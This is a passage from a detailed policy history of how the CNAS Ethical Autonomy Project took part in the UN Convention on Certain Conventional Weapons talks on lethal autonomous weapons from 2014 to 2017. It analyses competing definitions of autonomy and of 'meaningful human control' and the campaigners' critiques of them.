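# The CNAS Ethical Autonomy Project in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2014–2017

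## How the talks worked and how CNAS took part

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets on their own once a person has switched them on. States first met to discuss them at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By the end of 2017 they had still not agreed on a definition. Researchers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also attended the talks: Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official; Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania; and Kelley Sayler, a research associate. As the Ethical Autonomy Project, they gave presentations, made statements and wrote short papers for delegates.

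Some of CNAS's proposals resemble what states later said, but the resemblance is hard to interpret. Scharre had earlier led the drafting of the United States' policy on autonomous weapons, and American diplomats also presented that policy in Geneva. A phrase that appears in both a CNAS paper and a government's statement may have passed from one to the other, or it may have come to both from the Pentagon.

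### The convention and its meetings

The CCW restricts or prohibits conventional weapons that states judge excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The fourth, from 1995, pre-emptively banned blinding lasers, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite it.

Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch followed the talks closely as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2013. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2016) recalled two earlier failures of the consensus method. In 1996 the CCW produced only a weak protocol on landmines, so Canada took the subject elsewhere, and a separate treaty banned them the next year. After talks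 on cluster munitions deadlocked in 2006, Norway began an initiative outside the convention that led to a treaty in 2008. Campaigners could therefore threaten to leave the CCW, which presumably gave even reluctant governments some reason to keep talking.

The CCW took up autonomous weapons quickly. Human Rights Watch published its first report on them in November 2012. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented another to the Human Rights Council, and several of the states that responded, including the United States, Britain and France, wanted the CCW to address the issue. On 15 November 2013, CCW states decided to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS (decision reproduced in Wareham, 2014, *Report on Activities*). They gave the meeting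 no instruction to negotiate or produce a text. The chair, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, was to report back "under his own responsibility", so his summary committed nobody else.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the CCW's formal working body. The CCW uses open-ended GGEs, which admit any interested state, including states outside the treaty, as well as non-governmental organisations. Wareham (2015) notes in *Report on Activities* that a GGE's key documents appear in the official UN languages, which makes the work easier for smaller delegations to follow. CCW states had used such groups to deal with landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions, so moving to one raised the expectation of a concrete result. Informal meetings on LAWS took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the GGE first met in November 2017.

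### How an outsider could act

Invited speakers were best placed to shape the discussion. The chair chose them, and they opened each thematic session before delegates replied. On the first afternoon in April 2015, for example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Italian professor Andrea Omicini and Scharre spoke on the state of the technology, then took questions from Canada, Cuba, Britain and others. Few governments had a national policy by this stage, as Wareham had remarked after the first meeting. Speakers could therefore describe a problem and offer terms for discussing it to delegations that had not yet chosen their own.

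The position also brought scrutiny. When Horowitz presented a survey later that week, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics in the Campaign, asked about the survey's method. Russia and Sierra Leone also discussed the survey.

An organisation without an invitation could still speak from the floor, usually after the states and international bodies had finished, but this counted for less. In April 2016 the general statements of CNAS and the Campaign's members were delayed until the second morning. Wareham noted that copies of the chair's draft recommendations were already going round the room while the non-governmental speakers were talking.

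Much of the work took place outside the plenary. The Campaign held side events every day of the 2014 meeting. Between the annual meetings, the US Naval War College, the London institute Chatham House and the International Committee of the Red Cross ran workshops or conferences where campaigners, lawyers and officials could argue without having to deliver national statements. Anyone could also write a short paper and time it for a week when delegates had a decision to make.

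### The project and the Pentagon directive

CNAS launched the Ethical Autonomy Project in October 2014, five months after Scharre had spoken at the first meeting. CNAS (2014) lists the co-directors as Horowitz, Scharre and Ben FitzGerald, who ran the think tank's technology programme. They planned to publish reports, hold public events and act as a clearinghouse for research "produced by all sides". Their stated goal was to help states, activists, academics and militaries think through autonomy in weapons, and to balance ethics and strategic stability (the condition in which states have little incentive to start or escalate a war) against "technological opportunities and future warfighting needs". Their concern with warfighting needs set the project apart from campaigning groups. Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had also been invited to speak that May, welcomed the launch in *New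 CNAS Program on Autonomous Weapons* (2014) and recommended the project's bibliography.

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private American charity, funded the project. The grant gave the project some distance from the Pentagon, whose policies it discussed, but the project was still linked to the Pentagon through its people.

Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 (The Cipher Brief's biographical page, *Paul Scharre*). There he led the working group that drafted DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons (C4ISRNET, *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons*, 2019). The department issued the directive in November 2012, the same month as the Human Rights Watch report. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive's later revision but acknowledges that no country had published so detailed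 a policy before the original.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it when the text came out. Its stated purpose is to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful, and it lists software errors, enemy hacking and human mistakes among the causes. It makes senior officials responsible for overseeing how the department develops, tests and fields these weapons. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase that American delegates repeated in Geneva.

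The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this phrase requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The person does not have to be "in the loop", in the sense of approving each action. The directive also does not forbid any particular weapon. Scharre told C4ISRNET that it sets out a process for reviewing weapons and leaves open what the department's overall policy on human control should be.

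Horowitz later joined the Pentagon and led the January 2023 revision of its directive on autonomous weapons. He called the revision "not a major policy change," Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch welcomed some new safeguards but objected to changes in the definitions. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

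Of the three CNAS authors, Scharre led the drafting of the American policy before the talks, and Horowitz led its revision years afterwards. Scharre could explain from experience how a defence ministry had turned these questions into rules. This is a reason to take their technical knowledge seriously, but also to use the word "independent" with care. Scharre's history is directly relevant to where CNAS's vocabulary came from, whereas the post Horowitz held in 2023 is not evidence of his position in 2015.

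### Between the campaigners and the governments

The project's first intervention came in November 2014, in the week when CCW states were to decide whether to continue the talks. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, a two-page brief for delegates, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) advised states to renew the mandate and to use the next round to go further into technical questions and clarify the terminology. Their description of LAWS follows the definition in the Pentagon's directive almost word for word, but the brief does not mention the directive. A delegate who took the definition from the brief would have been using American policy language, perhaps without knowing it.

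States renewed the mandate that month, by consensus, for a five-day meeting in April 2015. The brief deserves little credit for this, because every delegation that spoke in the opening debate in May had already welcomed work on the subject in the CCW, and the Campaign was already asking for a GGE, which was more than CNAS wanted. The wish for more technical discussion was also met, though the increase was small, from a session and a half in the 2014 programme to two sessions in 2015.

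The CNAS authors did not oppose the Campaign, but they asked for further discussion and did not endorse a ban. They treated "meaningful human control", the standard that the British group Article 36 had proposed in 2013, as an activists' suggestion that still needed to be defined. But they also told governments that the weapons raised serious legal and moral questions and that simple versions were already possible, which gave little support to states hoping to delay.

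CNAS kept up working relations with the campaigners. It held workshops in Washington on meaningful human control in December 2014 and on ethical autonomy in February 2015, and Wareham lists both among the meetings that Campaign representatives attended. Wareham and Horowitz also belonged to the same working group, and CNAS's *Experts on the Future of Autonomous Weapons* presents its members' hopes for the UN talks. The project's page on the CNAS website referred readers to the Campaign, Article 36, ICRAC and the Red Cross. These contacts make it harder to treat CNAS as a mouthpiece for the Pentagon. They also complicate any claim of influence, since ideas could move in both directions at a workshop, and a paper written afterward may reflect the campaigners' thinking as well as its authors'.

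Even sympathetic observers seem to have been unsure how to classify CNAS. Wareham, describing the 2015 opening debate, names six Campaign members who spoke and reports that all the non-governmental speakers urged a ban, but does not mention CNAS. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists a CNAS statement at the very end of the same debate in its *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*.

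### What CNAS did, and who else had the floor

In 2014, Scharre spoke in the opening technical session about existing systems and whether they were becoming more autonomous, according to Reaching Critical Will's list, *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*. CNAS's own notice, *Autonomous Weapons at the United Nations* (Scharre and Sayler, 2016), places both Scharre and Sayler in Geneva in 2016.

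| Date | Occasion | CNAS's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | First informal meeting, 87 countries | Scharre is one of 18 invited speakers | Wareham; Reaching Critical Will |
| November 2014 | Annual meeting of CCW states | Two-page brief urges states to renew the mandate | Horowitz and colleagues |
| December 2014 and February 2015 | Workshops in Washington | CNAS hosts; Campaign members attend | Wareham |
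| April 2015 | Second informal meeting, 90 countries | Scharre and Horowitz are among 30 invited speakers; floor statements on 13, 15 and 17 April | Wareham; Reaching Critical Will |
| April 2016 | Third informal meeting, 94 countries | Scharre and Sayler attend; CNAS makes a general statement | Scharre and Sayler; Wareham |

CNAS was most visible in April 2015. Besides the three statements in the table, Wareham noted a short remark from CNAS on 14 April that weapons able to select targets without human intervention already existed. The chair invited 34 speakers to the talks a year later. None of those who opened the sessions on mapping autonomy and on working definitions came from CNAS, although these subjects were closest to its work. Richard Moyes of Article 36 was one of the speakers on definitions.

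CNAS had two of the thirty speaking places in 2015. According to the affiliations that Reaching Critical Will gives, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs and the European University Institute also had two each. Horowitz is listed under his university, so a delegate reading the list would have seen only one speaker from CNAS.

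The chairs picked speakers with differing opinions. In 2014 they set the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thought a ban premature, against Noel Sharkey of ICRAC. The 2015 speakers included Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and the lawyers William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, who rejected both a ban and a moratorium. The speakers were less balanced by gender. All 18 in 2014 were men, and women made up 10 of the 30 in 2015 and 12 of the 34 in 2016.

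The experts were even less balanced by geography. Heyns spoke in 2015 as a UN rapporteur. Of the other 29 experts, only Monika Chansoria, from a military research centre in Delhi, came from an institution outside Europe and North America, and eight belonged to American universities or organisations. At the end of that meeting, China asked that chairs and experts be chosen with an equitable geographic spread. The World Council of Churches made a related complaint from the floor, saying the meeting had heard very little from states that could not acquire such weapons and would be attacked with them.

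## What counts as an autonomous weapon: Scharre's talks and the primer for delegates

When the first technical session opened on the afternoon of 13 May 2014, delegates had no definition of autonomous weapons. Raja Chatila, of France's national research centre, spoke first and described an autonomous weapon as a system that can "decide and act" without help from another agent. Scharre spoke next and, according to Wareham, asked where the human belongs in the loop and pointed out that people define autonomous weapons differently, by the level of human control, the machine's complexity, or the tasks it performs. Although Chatila had just said that machines could decide, Scharre warned delegates not to anthropomorphise them, because machines respond to inputs from their environment and do not make "decisions".

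Two months later Scharre published a written version on the law blog Just Security, complaining of "a strong sense of confusion" in the talks. People were using "autonomous" for anything from a robot vacuum cleaner to the Terminator. The post also disclosed that Scharre had helped shape the Pentagon's policy, a fact that CNAS's briefs for delegates left out.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Scharre gave the fullest account at the second meeting, on 13 April 2015. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), the text of that talk, describes three dimensions of autonomy along which a system can vary separately.

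The first is the relationship between the person and the machine. A semi-autonomous machine stops and waits for a person to approve its next action, so the person is "in the loop". A supervised machine does not wait, but a person "on the loop" can stop it. With a fully autonomous machine, the person is "out of the loop" and cannot intervene.

The second dimension is complexity. People tend to call simple machines automatic, rule-based ones automated, and the most sophisticated ones autonomous or intelligent. A mechanical thermostat, a programmable one and one that learns its owner's habits fall at different points on this scale, although all three do the same job. Scharre thought the boundaries between these terms were too vague to be very useful.

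Scharre called the third dimension, the task, "undoubtedly the most important". A toaster and a landmine are both very simple, and both work without a person once set going, so they are alike on the first two dimensions. The enormous difference in danger comes entirely from what they do. A single machine can also be autonomous in one task and not in another. For example, a self-driving car changes lanes by itself, but a passenger chooses the destination. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a weapon is autonomous without specifying the task.

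Scharre said the relevant task for the Geneva talks was deciding to attack specific targets. Militaries had long automated other parts of an attack, such as tracking a target or steering a missile towards it. A weapon that chose its own targets would be new, but it would not have to be clever. The chess computer Deep Blue played on its own without being self-aware. Scharre expected the first autonomous weapons to be systems such as loitering missiles or undersea vehicles that hunt submarines, because telling soldiers from civilians on land was difficult.

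Others had already put forward much of this. In 2012, Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop, and Heyns used the same terms in 2013. At an expert meeting in March 2014, two months before Scharre's first talk, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined autonomous weapons as those that can independently select and attack targets, and drew attention to autonomy in these "critical functions". Scharre seems to have added the separation of the three ideas and the argument for putting the task first.

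### The definitions, and three weapons to test them

CNAS turned the scheme into definitions in February 2015. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz 2015) starts from the common-sense idea that an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own, then makes it more precise. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that is intended, once someone has activated it, to select and engage particular targets that no person has decided to attack. A human-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but operators can monitor and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon may automate some targeting functions, but it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has decided on.

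The changes from the Pentagon's directive are small but deliberate. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, as CNAS's own brief had in November 2014. The new definition refers to what people intend the weapon to do, a test that the directive had applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. All three definitions mention a human decision, made or not made, and none mentions a decision by the machine, in keeping with the warning Scharre gave delegates in 2014. He and Horowitz explained that language about machine decisions "could raise murky issues of machine intelligence and free will".

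Two of their examples attack enemy radars. The American HARM is a homing missile with a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed above 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. That is too short to search for a target, so whoever fires it must already know of a particular radar, or the missile is wasted. Because a person has chosen the target, the missile is semi-autonomous.

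The Israeli Harpy is slower and flies much further. It can cover 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. It flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. The person who launches it knows what kind of target it will attack but not which one, and cannot intervene afterwards. The Harpy therefore counts as fully autonomous, even though its seeker may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's.

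The American Aegis system, which defends ships, belongs in the supervised category. In its automatic wartime mode, it fires at incoming missiles or aircraft that meet preset criteria, because a crew could not approve each shot in time. The crew can shut it down, but perhaps only after it has fired at a wrong target.

The categories do not rank weapons by how much control a person has after launch. An Aegis crew can stop its system, while a pilot cannot call back a "fire and forget" missile, yet only the missile counts as semi-autonomous. An inspector also cannot always tell a weapon's category from its hardware. Scharre gave the example of the sensor fuzed weapon, an American bomb that scatters small homing munitions over a group of tanks. It is semi-autonomous when a pilot drops it on tanks already identified as the target, but Scharre conceded that it would be selecting its own targets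 if a pilot dropped it blindly into an area.

### Gubrud's objection

This dependence on intention drew the sharpest criticism of the scheme. Mark Gubrud (2015), a physicist who wanted a ban on weapons that hunt for their own targets, published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 12 April 2015, the day before the second meeting opened. Gubrud had been arguing with Scharre and Horowitz since 2014, and thought their new definition differed little from the Pentagon's.

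The label matters in American policy because the 2012 directive required three senior officials to certify a new lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, while exempting semi-autonomous weapons. Yet Gubrud pointed out that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one, provided that a human has "selected" the target. The directive leaves open what selecting involves. An operator might specify a target by its location, type or behaviour, perhaps before the weapon has begun to look for it.

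Gubrud's example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the United States planned to deploy in 2018. In the manufacturer's video it steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet and identifies the one ship it will attack, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud also rejected the idea that machines do not make decisions. A missile approaching an unknown ship has to compare uncertain sensor data with a stored description. Because the match is never certain, somebody has to set a threshold below certainty for the missile to be able to attack.

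Scharre and Horowitz had answered an earlier form of this criticism in their February paper. If a homing munition counts as autonomous because it has a seeker, they wrote, then autonomous weapons are nearly 75 years old and "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". They saw a significant difference between a munition fired at a target a person has chosen and a weapon that searches a wide area for its own targets. Gubrud replied that the concern was about the future.

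Their answer works for the torpedoes of the Second World War, which submariners fired at ships they had already found. It is much less convincing for the anti-ship missile, which searches for targets as a Harpy does, but within a fleet that someone has chosen. Gubrud proposed to treat any weapon that operates without further human intervention as autonomous, and then to exempt particular classes, such as defences against incoming munitions, subject to limits. That would close the loophole, but states would have to bargain over the exemptions, and many of the same disputes would recur. Gubrud accepted this, and thought that drawing a line mattered more than where states drew it.

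### The primer as a briefing document

On 7 April 2015, six days before the second meeting, CNAS published *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015), a four-page version of its views for readers with little time. Most of the headings are questions, such as "Do LAWS Exist Today?" and "Are LAWS Illegal?", and the answers are mostly short bullet points. Two boxes give the definitions and a short account of meaningful human control. A delegate could have found an answer in it during a session more easily than in the 23-page February paper.

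A year earlier, the campaigners had circulated a similar memorandum to delegates, Article 36's *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2014), which also tried to define the terms. It objected to limiting the subject to killing, since a weapon may also injure people or damage property and the environment.

The figure delegates were most likely to remember from the primer was that "over 30 nations" already operated human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases or vehicles. It came from the February paper, where Scharre and Horowitz name exactly 30 countries that "employ or have in development" at least one such system. The primer's wording is therefore a little stronger than the list supports. South Africa, for instance, seems to be listed only because of a vehicle-protection system due in 2015, for which Scharre and Horowitz found interested buyers but no confirmed operator.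 But they name only 16 of the 25 navies that use Phalanx, an American ship-defense system, so the true total may well have been above 30.

The number made it harder to dismiss autonomous weapons as science fiction, but it also meant that a broad ban would take existing defences away from many of the governments at the talks. Scharre and Horowitz had the second point in mind when they wrote that a definition covering "wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong".

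According to the primer, no specific rule of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, prohibits LAWS. Any use must still comply with general rules such as distinction (telling military targets from civilians) and proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain), so some uses might be lawful and others not.

The answer on dignity is weaker. It is that IHL protects civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight, but gives other combatants no "right to a dignified death", and that armies have not customarily allowed them one. This is hard to dispute as a statement about the conduct of war, but the objection states had raised was mainly about who decides to use lethal force. *Humanitarian arms control*, by Boulanin and Grip, records that Austria, Germany and Sweden had said in 2014 that handing a machine the right to make that decision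 was ethically unacceptable. A soldier killed by shellfire may die no better than one killed by a robot, but a person chose to fire the shell at a target.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow later based the objection on respect, arguing that autonomous weapons, unlike widely accepted ones, fail to show it to enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, denies that the two kinds of weapon differ in this way. CNAS seems to have meant something close to this, but the reply argues it better because it addresses the moral claim directly. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) treats the question as still open, and as separate from whether the weapons can comply with the law.

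The primer discusses ethics under a separate heading. It says that LAWS might reduce civilian deaths by being more precise, but might also lead to more killing by letting people shift moral responsibility for it onto machines. It adds that human soldiers sometimes hold back when the law would allow them to kill, and sometimes commit war crimes, and that a machine might do neither.

On 14 April, the day after Scharre's talk, the project proposed practical limits on LAWS. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues* (2015) suggests using them only where there are no civilians, such as under the sea, limiting how long and over how large an area they operate, and designing them to attack only military hardware. It also calls for strict testing in realistic conditions. CNAS expected some states to keep developing the weapons even if a ban largely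 succeeded, so it looked for ways to make them safer to use.

A year later, the ICRC listed very similar limits on the task, the targets, the area and the time, together with a way for people to switch the weapon off. It had drawn them from missile defences already in service, which CNAS had also studied, so the two organisations could easily have reached their lists separately.

### What states and chairs took up

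Among official texts, the chair's report on the 2014 meeting contains the passage that most clearly resembles Scharre's list. Boulanin and Grip quote it: "some experts" explain that levels of autonomy depend on the degree of human engagement with the system, the environment, the system's function and the complexity of its tasks. Apart from the environment, these factors roughly match his. But the chair did not name the experts, and Chatila had also called autonomy a "relative notion" that afternoon.

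The American delegation came closest to Scharre's language. In the discussion after the two talks, it said that "weapons systems don't make decisions" and that humans set the criteria against which machines match their inputs. The delegation may have been echoing the warning Scharre had given a few minutes earlier, but more probably it and Scharre were both drawing on the thinking behind the directive. It also said that there were "no clean dividing lines" on the spectrum of autonomy, and Scharre and Horowitz made much the same point about complexity the following February. Any borrowing could have gone in either direction.

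France took a different view in the same discussion. It called a definition premature, but associated autonomy with unpredictable action, adaptation to a changing environment and artificial intelligence able to teach itself. The disagreement had not narrowed by the end of the 2015 meeting. CNAS's *Postgame* (2015), published eleven days later, describes three incompatible ideas among states. Some thought many existing drones were LAWS, others counted only systems that select and engage targets on their own, and a third group counted only adaptive machines with human-level cognition.

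By April 2016 more states were ready to offer definitions. The table summarises some of those in Wareham's account, with the closest of Scharre's three dimensions beside each.

| State | What would make a weapon a LAWS, April 2016 | Nearest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| France | Moves, selects and engages targets, and adapts to unpredictable surroundings | Complexity |
| United Kingdom | Understands a commander's intent and chooses actions without human oversight | Complexity |
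| Italy | Adapts to changing environments regardless of its programming | Complexity |
| Switzerland | Carries out tasks governed by IHL in place of a human, notably in targeting | Task |
| Pakistan | Can select targets | Task |
| Netherlands | Selects and engages targets without any human involvement or control | Task and human role |
| Japan | Identifies targets and decides to attack without meaningful human control | Task and human role |
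| Poland | Lacks meaningful human control | Human role |

France, Britain and Italy defined LAWS mainly by how sophisticated the machine is, though Scharre had told delegates to consider that separately from what the machine does. Under the British definition, neither the Harpy nor any system in CNAS's list of 30 countries would count. CNAS (2015) had already quoted Britain's view that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist. Such a narrow definition suits a government that does not want restrictions on the weapons it has, and India complained in 2016 that the definitions on offer were "self-serving". But the wish to avoid a ban cannot fully explain these definitions, because Egypt wanted a ban and also associated full autonomy with artificial intelligence that learns.

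Switzerland came closest to Scharre's approach. In its working paper, it focused on tasks and chose not to draw a line yet between acceptable and unacceptable systems. New Zealand and Canada supported the approach, and Russia thought the Swiss definition worth discussing. CNAS is not the obvious source even of this approach. New Zealand, Japan, Pakistan and Cuba all spoke of "critical functions", which was the ICRC's term. Scharre and Horowitz had suggested replacing "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" with "self-targeted" and "human-targeted", but no state in Wareham's summary of the session used either term.

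No state in that summary names CNAS as a source either, although such a short account would probably have left out a citation. There are clearer signs of influence among institutions that study the subject. NATO's transformation command put a chapter by Scharre at the front of a volume on autonomous systems. The definitions chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* opens with a section called "Autonomy: a three-dimensional concept". Diplomats read work of this kind, so Scharre's scheme may have reached some of them without being credited to CNAS.

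The 2016 meeting recommended that a GGE identify the "characteristics" of LAWS and elaborate a "working definition". Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* reports that the questions for delegates at one of the group's later sessions included whether autonomy belongs to a weapon as a whole or to its separate tasks, whether limits on time and area matter, and whether to treat weapons aimed at people differently from weapons aimed at objects. CNAS had raised all of these questions over two days in April 2015. At the later session, delegations were still discussing the need for a working definition.

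## What meaningful human control requires: the March 2015 paper and the floor statements

States could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, but they found it easier to agree that people should stay in control of weapons. The usual phrase for this was "meaningful human control", which Article 36 introduced in April 2013 in a paper on British policy. Wareham describes the need to keep such control over targeting and attacks as the main common ground among states in 2014. It probably helped that the phrase was vague, because a delegate could support it without deciding which weapons it would forbid.

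Campaigners, though, had a definite use for the term "meaningful human control". Wareham writes that for them it "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban". Requiring states to preserve human control has the same result as prohibiting them from building weapons without it, but governments that liked the phrase had not necessarily agreed to a ban.

CNAS held a workshop on the phrase "meaningful human control" in December 2014. Three months later, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They warned that without a definition, the phrase could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", or states might write it into an agreement and base bad policy on it.

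### What the phrase might add to the law

Horowitz and Scharre found two views of what human control adds to the law of war. In one view, it adds no new rule. The law is the same whether a soldier strikes a blow, launches a missile from a drone or sends out a weapon that finds its own targets, and human control is a principle of design and use that helps people obey the law.

The other view, which they call "maximalist", is that human control is a requirement in its own right, equal to distinction and proportionality, so a weapon that met every existing rule would still be illegal without it. Some who hold this view, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, think the requirement has always existed, but that nobody needed to state it while humans directly controlled all force.

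The maximalists have to explain what could still be wrong with a weapon that obeys the law. Horowitz and Scharre took three concerns from the maximalists' writings, one of which is accountability. A weapon might comply with the law when it works, then malfunction and hit the wrong target. People built it and sent it out, but none of them chose that target, so perhaps nobody answers for the deaths. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot air defences in Iraq that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots.

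Another concern is moral responsibility. Weighing likely civilian deaths against a military advantage is a moral judgment as well as a legal one, and some writers, including Heyns, think a person should make it even if a machine could reach a lawful answer. The last concern is controllability. Armies generally do not want weapons they cannot control, but an army that fears falling behind may accept more risk, and a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets.

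Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between the two views. They said that any useful definition had to deal with all three concerns.

### The test of existing weapons

They also required that the definition not rule out weapons that armies use today without controversy, some of which make civilian deaths less likely. This requirement shapes the rest of the paper. One reason for it was that governments would reject a definition that ruled out such weapons. They also pointed out that the campaigners were worried about future weapons. A definition that ruled out even the catapult would not identify what is new about autonomy.

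Horowitz and Scharre mainly criticized ICRAC's May 2014 standard, which required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and to be able to react to any changes since the attack was planned. Someone also had to take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and there had to be a quick way to suspend or abort it. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock after throwing it.

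Horowitz and Scharre viewed Article 36's 2013 standard more favorably. It requires adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Horowitz and Scharre preferred "adequate" to "full", so they had to say how much information is adequate.

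To find out, they looked at how people already use force: a squad entering a building, a dogfight, air strikes on planned and unplanned targets, missiles and torpedoes at sea, and automated air defences. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

- Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
- They have "sufficient information to ensure the lawfulness" of an attack, judged by their knowledge of the weapon, its target and the circumstances.
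- The designers have built and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, "to ensure effective control".

Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that both campaigners' standards already included the idea of informed action. The component on design, testing and training draws on UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and on the Pentagon's directive. Their main addition was to specify that a person needs enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. Nobody needs to know everything, because a pilot, for example, may rely on the lawyers and commanders who approved a target, and each person is responsible for their own part.

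This measure puts the paper closer to the view that control is a way of complying with existing law, despite the paper's claim to be neutral. Someone who thinks a lawful attack can still be wrong will find that the paper requires a conscious human decision but gives no guidance on what the person must weigh beyond the law.

The components do not fully close the accountability gap either. If a well-trained operator makes an informed decision and the weapon then malfunctions, the operator has done nothing wrong. Any responsibility must then lie with designers, testers or commanders, and it may be hard to establish. Horowitz and Scharre conceded that ensuring accountability in different scenarios needed more research.

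### Three cases

The table applies both standards to three of the paper's cases. The verdicts under ICRAC's standard follow from a literal reading of its wording and are not ICRAC's own.

| Case | Horowitz and Scharre's standard | ICRAC's 2014 standard |
|---|---|---|
| A person presses a button whenever a light goes on, and a weapon fires | Fails: the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences | Fails: no awareness of the target area and no deliberation |
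| A pilot fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range | Passes: the pilot uses sensor data and other knowledge to make a judgment | Fails: awareness is incomplete, there may be only seconds to think, and the pilot may be unable to abort |
| A crew switches on an air defence that then fires by itself | Passes: the crew sets the rules, activates the system and supervises it | Fails on deliberation about each target, but passes on the means to stop the attack |

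Both sides used the light bulb example to show that a person can press a button without being in control. Asaro and Article 36 had used versions of it before CNAS did.

The pilot is a harder case than the paper allows. All the information about the enemy aircraft comes from machines, and a computer guides the missile after launch. Unlike the person watching the bulb, the pilot knows other things about the weapon and the situation, and can decline to fire. That difference may become quite small when the pilot has only a few seconds to decide and a screen marks the aircraft as hostile. ICRAC's demand for time to deliberate is unrealistic in air combat, but it addresses this problem, while Horowitz and Scharre's standard sets no minimum time.

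The air-defence system raises a different difficulty because its crew switches it on before the incoming missiles appear. The crew knows what kind of target the system will attack, but not which particular ones. If that is enough information, a person who launches a Harpy, which CNAS classes as fully autonomous, seems to have enough too. The air-defence crew can intervene and the person who launches the Harpy cannot, but Horowitz and Scharre do not require that ability. They say that trained operators have effective control even over weapons they cannot recall. Their standard therefore does not clearly exclude the weapons that had prompted the debate.

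### Whether current practice should set the standard

The most serious problem with the paper is probably that its standard is drawn from what armies already do, and so will tend to approve of existing practice. Horowitz and Scharre write that supervised air defences have been in use for decades without raising significant questions about whether they are legal or appropriate, but their own example of the accountability gap is the Patriot, which is an air defence system.

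Wareham's account of the April 2015 meeting records no direct reply to the paper, but several campaigners addressed the issue. In its closing statement, ICRAC (2015) asked for a more open discussion of how existing semi-autonomous weapons, automated defences and remotely operated weapons "are kept under meaningful human control". Horowitz and Scharre had assumed that they are, but ICRAC wanted governments to show it. Earlier in the week, ICRAC had also said that meaningful human control was meant to be a normative standard, not a technical one.

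Human Rights Watch said in the session on law that military lawyers had called each of the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary, and that the bans had saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Armies had used landmines and cluster munitions for decades before the treaties, so long use does not show that a weapon is acceptable. Horowitz and Scharre could answer that they meant only to protect weapons "used without controversy", but their test would then depend on who has complained so far, and a campaign against an existing weapon could change the result.

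The objection weakens the test more than it weakens the three components. A crew that is badly trained, or that fires whenever the screen prompts it to, fails to meet the components no matter how common such crews are. Still, a government that wanted to keep its current weapons would have little reason to worry about the components.

### Each attack, or a higher level

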